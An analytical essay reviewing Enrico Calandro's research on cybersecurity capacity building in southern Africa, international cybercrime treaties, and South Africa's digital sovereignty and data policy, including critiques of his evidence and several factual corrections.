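Calandro thinks African states need much stronger cybersecurity, but he is wary of foreign donors' projects and of laws that give governments more control over the internet. He examines the donor projects in *Unpacking Cyber-Capacity Building in Shaping Cyberspace Governance*, a 2019 paper with Nils Berglund. He discusses the laws in a book chapter, *South African Digital Sovereignty at the Crossroad of Securitization and Development* (2024).

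Berglund was a research fellow at Research ICT Africa and later worked on cyber diplomacy and capacity building at the EU Institute for Security Studies, according to EU Cyber Direct's *Nils Berglund*. In 2021 he and Calandro wrote another paper, on whether African states were moving towards common positions in international cybersecurity talks. Calandro cited the paper, then unpublished, in his chapter as evidence that smaller organisations with less money are the most exposed to attack.

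### Why capacity building did not produce common rules

Calandro and Berglund presented the 2019 paper in Berlin at the annual symposium of GigaNet, an academic network on internet governance. They asked why capacity building had failed to harmonise cyber policy in SADC, much as Calandro's thesis had asked about telecommunications rules. They mapped the region's projects and laws, and interviewed five of the 19 people they invited.

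They concluded that better coordination would help the region more than new binding treaties. This is plausible where many donors work separately. One donor might help a country draft a cybercrime law on a European model while another trains the neighbouring country's officials from different material. Both projects can succeed and still make the two countries' approaches less alike. A new treaty would not prevent that, because each country would still need outside help to carry it out.

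Five interviews are a weak basis for explaining the policies of 16 states, though. Even if each interviewee came from a different country, 11 countries were not represented, and the five who agreed to talk may have had different views from the 14 who did not. The mapping is stronger evidence because other researchers can check it, but it can only show that the laws differ, not why. A simpler explanation is that there was not much to harmonise, since C3SA later found that few SADC countries had a comprehensive cybersecurity strategy.

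### Whose interests capacity building serves

Calandro and Berglund repeated the thesis's argument that capacity building serves donors' interests, and added that it also serves companies, which may win customers.

In a paper on South Africa's cyber strategy for the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, Buchan and Devanny are unusually open about the diplomatic motive. They discuss how South Africa is likely to position itself in international negotiations, and note its reluctance to condemn Russia's invasion of Ukraine. They suggest that "like-minded states, such as the United States" concentrate on capacity building that fits South Africa's development plans. This might well benefit South Africa, but it would also help American diplomacy.

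Calandro makes a similar point about the EU in his chapter. Drawing on another researcher's work, he writes that African data rules are quietly converging with European ones under the label of "technical assistance". He had worked for the EU-funded Cyber4Dev by the time the chapter appeared.

The governments that receive help have their own motives too. The 2019 paper gives evidence that some of them used cybersecurity law for surveillance and internet shutdowns. Calandro also notes that two SADC members, Tanzania and Zimbabwe, restricted access to the internet or social media in 2020. Better coordination among donors cannot solve this problem, because training that helps police collect electronic evidence also helps a government that wants to watch its critics. Donors could insist on legal safeguards first, but then they would again be setting terms for the recipients, which Calandro's thesis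 had criticised.

The best argument for capacity building is that donors and recipients often need the same thing. NUPI, a Norwegian institute that was a partner in C3SA, argues that the internet is "only as strong as its weakest link". Criminals can use poorly protected computers in one country to attack people in another, so donors that help secure them also protect their own citizens. NUPI also calls for more support for regional partners in sub-Saharan Africa. It had an obvious interest in saying so, but the argument is still sound, and Calandro's work at C3SA suggests that he accepted it.

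Part of his diagnosis still applied six years after the paper. In *Between Ambition and Pragmatism*, Barmpaliou and Pawlak (2025) were looking for strategies to manage fragmentation in the field.

### Would binding treaties work better?

The African Union's Malabo Convention supports the paper's doubts about treaties. The union adopted it in 2014, but it did not enter into force until 2023 because too few members had ratified it.

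The Budapest Convention, a Council of Europe cybercrime treaty that countries outside Europe can join, has been much more widely adopted. The Council of Europe's *State of signatures, ratifications and accessions to the Convention on Cybercrime* (2026) lists 82 parties as of June 2026. Another 13 states had been invited to join, including Malawi, Mozambique and Seychelles from the SADC region.

Such a treaty can change national law even before states ratify it. Between 30 and 40 countries have been reforming their laws in line with the convention's second protocol, on electronic evidence, according to CADE's *Council of Europe report shows near-global adoption of cybercrime laws*. By June 2026, only four of the protocol's 52 signatories had ratified it. These reforms are the strongest evidence against the 2019 paper's conclusion, because countries are adopting similar rules with a treaty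 as their common model.

The newer UN Convention against Cybercrime opened for signature in Hanoi on 25 October 2025. South Africa signed that day, according to the Dutch Treaty Database's *Verdrag van de Verenigde Naties tegen cybercriminaliteit*. The database's *United Nations Convention against Cybercrime* shows that Botswana and Madagascar signed in September 2026, bringing the total to 95 signatories, including ten of SADC's 16 members. Only Azerbaijan, Qatar and Vietnam had ratified it by the end of that month. The convention needs 40 ratifications to enter into force, according to Help Net Security's *72 states sign first global UN Convention against Cybercrime*.

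GI-TOC, an organisation that studies transnational organised crime, says so many countries signed the treaty because they see "genuine opportunities" in it, above all for cooperation across borders. Police investigating a fraud often need records from a company abroad, and a shared treaty gives them a legal way to ask.

But the first ratifications also show that a binding treaty may constrain states very little. All three countries rejected the clause that would send disputes between states to the International Court of Justice. Vietnam added that it would apply the convention's provisions through its own law rather than directly. The convention's effect will therefore depend on national legislators, police and courts, so capacity building is still needed. Treaties and coordinated help complement each other more than the 2019 paper's conclusion suggests.

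### South Africa as a "digital swing state"

Calandro's chapter appeared online on 31 December 2024 in *Digital Sovereignty in the BRICS Countries* (Jiang and Belli, 2024), a book about Brazil, Russia, India, China and South Africa. Jiang and Belli describe him as "a cybersecurity capacity building consultant and researcher" and date his work as a researcher at Research ICT Africa to 2010–2019, which confirms the starting date that his thesis suggests. A footnote in his chapter still calls him a senior research associate there.

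Calandro starts from a definition of digital sovereignty as a state's right to govern its network in its national interest, chiefly for security, privacy and commerce. He thinks the idea suits rich democracies better than emerging economies. A poorer state may lack the staff to restrain large technology companies, and its leaders may treat free expression as a threat to their power. Giving such a state more control could leave its citizens less free without making the country more independent.

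Calandro argues that South Africa depends on the United States for digital services, on China for equipment and on the EU for models of regulation. Yet he calls it a "digital swing state", adapting a term for middle powers such as Brazil, India and Turkey that are not firmly aligned with the United States or China. Both superpowers want these countries' support, so they can bargain with each, issue by issue.

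South Africa's bargaining power is weakest in the most basic technologies. Calandro lists artificial intelligence, semiconductors, quantum technology, 5G and cloud computing as technologies that the country mainly uses and does not make. In these fields, he writes, it may have to choose between trading with the United States and trading with China. This is the chapter's only remark on AI, and he does not discuss AI safety.

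Calandro's evidence from the UN shows that South Africa had some influence there. It was the only African member of the UN's expert group on state behaviour in cyberspace in 2009–2010, and from 2011 it chaired a separate UN group on cybercrime. It called for binding international law to hold states accountable. In 2020, however, it abstained on a Russian proposal to extend a wider round of UN talks by five years, because it preferred to put existing norms into practice before writing new ones. Calandro concludes that South Africa leans towards a new binding instrument, though these statements would fit an undecided government equally well. He reviewed its statements in the wider talks only to the end of 2021.

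He expected any UN cybercrime treaty to add little for South Africa, which he describes as already a signatory of the binding Budapest Convention. This overlooks the fact that South Africa signed the convention in 2001 but has never ratified it, so is not bound by it. South Africa quickly signed the UN treaty, which fits his view that it favours binding law. The signature is weaker evidence that South Africa is a swing state, because Russia, China, the EU and Britain also signed, and the United States was the only one of the largest powers that did not. Buchan and Devanny's remarks on Ukraine also give reason to doubt that South Africa is as free of political loyalties as the term implies.

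South Africa acted more clearly on its own interests in trade. Since 1998, members of the World Trade Organization have agreed not to charge customs duties on electronic transmissions, such as downloaded software. South Africa and India argued for suspending this ban because developing countries import far more of these products than they export. Calandro cites estimates that the ban costs South Africa $25 million a year at the duty rates it actually charges, or $37 million at the higher rates in its trade commitments.

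He equates the larger figure, 542 million rand, with 1% of South Africa's tax revenue in 2017. That must be a mistake, since the country collected more than a trillion rand that year, and 542 million is about 0.05% of that. The small sum supports his recommendation that South Africa put more effort into helping its companies sell online to other countries.

### When security justifies control

Securitization means presenting an issue as a security threat, which can then justify exceptional measures. Calandro draws on security scholars to explain how this happens with cybersecurity. Officials may warn of an unprecedented catastrophe and connect it to people's daily lives so that the public complies with new rules. Technical experts may also make a political choice look neutral.

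He thinks the danger is real. In 2021 ransomware, which locks an organisation's files until it pays, forced South Africa's state port and rail company, Transnet, to process cargo by hand. Another attack that year shut the justice department out of its systems. These incidents are better evidence than the growth rates he takes from Kaspersky, which sells security software and benefits from alarm. In a 2015 submission on the country's cybercrime bill, Research ICT Africa had asked for careful evidence of threats, to keep penalties in proportion to the crimes.

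Some of his examples of state control are stronger than others. He objects to a 2019 law that lets the Film and Publication Board order the removal of prohibited online content, because it defines harmful material vaguely and gives the board decisions that courts used to make. He also criticises the older procedure by which internet providers remove material after a complaint, because the person who posted it has no right to reply. This part of the chapter draws on a 2020 study he wrote with Gabriella Razzano, Alison Gillwald and others.

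He is less critical of the rules that made it a crime to spread deliberate falsehoods about COVID-19. Police made several arrests, but Calandro reports no evidence that the government abused the power and thinks the rules may have reduced the spread of rumours. He also welcomes parts of the Cybercrimes Act, most of which took effect in December 2021. It requires communications companies and banks to report offences and preserve evidence, but not to monitor everything their customers send or store.

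The investigative journalists of amaBhungane challenged the state's bulk interception of communications, and in 2019 South Africa's High Court ruled it unlawful because no law authorised it. Calandro credits the Constitutional Court with this ruling, but that court only confirmed it in 2021. The case complicates his claim that securitization is spreading through South African digital policy, since the courts reversed it in this instance.

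### The draft data and cloud policy

Calandro's main evidence of a more controlling approach is the draft National Policy on Data and Cloud, which South Africa's communications minister published on 1 April 2021. The draft aimed to help South Africans benefit from the economic value of data. It described it as a problem that foreign companies owned most of the data centres and cloud systems that held the country's data.

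The draft's solution was to declare that "data generated in South Africa shall be the property of South Africa". The government would act as trustee for all government data. The state would own data about the country's natural resources jointly with whoever had paid to collect it, and a new state computing centre would store that data. Calandro objects that the draft did not clearly define ownership or "data sovereignty". A foreign online shop, for example, could not have known whether its sales records belonged to the shop, its customers or the state.

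The draft also required companies to keep a copy of data inside South Africa, which he compares to Russia's approach. Elsewhere it allowed them to hold citizens' data abroad if they followed the country's data protection law, the POPI Act. That law lets personal data leave the country if, for example, the person consents or the recipient is legally bound to protect it to a similar standard. Calandro prefers this method, arguing that a state can keep its sovereignty by attaching legal guarantees to data that crosses its borders. Research ICT Africa also warned, in its response to the draft, that restrictions on data would hinder trade under the African free trade agreement.

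A provider's legal guarantees cannot fully protect data from foreign governments, a weakness he does not address. The US Cloud Act allows American authorities to demand data from American companies even when it is stored abroad, and ITWeb Brainstorm's *Can South Africa secure its cloud future?* reports that such laws have increased uncertainty about who controls data in the cloud. Keeping a local copy does not fully remove the risk either if the copy sits in an American company's data centre in Johannesburg. The draft's location rule would therefore have restricted trade without solving the problem of foreign ownership.

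South Africa published its final policy in May 2024, seven months before the chapter came out, but Calandro discusses only the draft, so his objections may not apply to the final version. The draft may also not have reflected official thinking well. Busani Ngcaweni, a professor at Johannesburg Business School, told ITWeb Brainstorm that digital sovereignty was not yet a dominant idea in South Africa and was absent even from discussions about moving to the cloud.

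Other researchers disagree about whether digital sovereignty achieves its aims. Belli and Jiang, in *Digital Sovereignty in the BRICS*, conclude that it is likely to reduce the undue influence of outsiders, provided the state is consistent and well organised. Jani (2026), in *Rethinking Digital Sovereignty*, argues from research in Kenya that it can make a country more dependent. Calandro's evidence gives little reason to think South Africa meets Belli and Jiang's condition. He describes a decade of ambitious plans for broadband and digital development that the government failed to carry out, partly because it split its communications ministry in two and delayed the release of radio spectrum.

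### His test for new measures

Calandro wants South Africa to judge security measures by proportionality, a legal test for limits on human rights. A measure must have a legitimate aim, be able to achieve it, go no further than necessary, and do enough good to justify the harm to people's rights.

He does not apply the test to the draft policy step by step, but the rule on local copies shows how it would work. Helping police investigate crime is a legitimate aim, and local copies might achieve it. The rule would probably fail the test's necessity requirement, because police could ask a court for the specific records they needed, or request them from another country under a treaty.

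He also calls for policy that puts people's safety before the protection of the state, in keeping with South Africa's 1996 constitution. This principle protects people less than it seems to. Calandro cites the surveillance scholar Jane Duncan, who warns that a broad idea of human security, covering food, health and the economy, can give intelligence agencies reasons to watch more of people's lives. Proportionality protects people better because a judge can use it to reject a particular measure.

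Neither principle will help much if the state cannot enforce the laws it already has. Calandro reports that South Africa's police lack training in cybercrime and that its data protection regulator is short of money while data breaches increase. He therefore wants the government to build skills in its public institutions so that they can enforce data protection and cybercrime laws.
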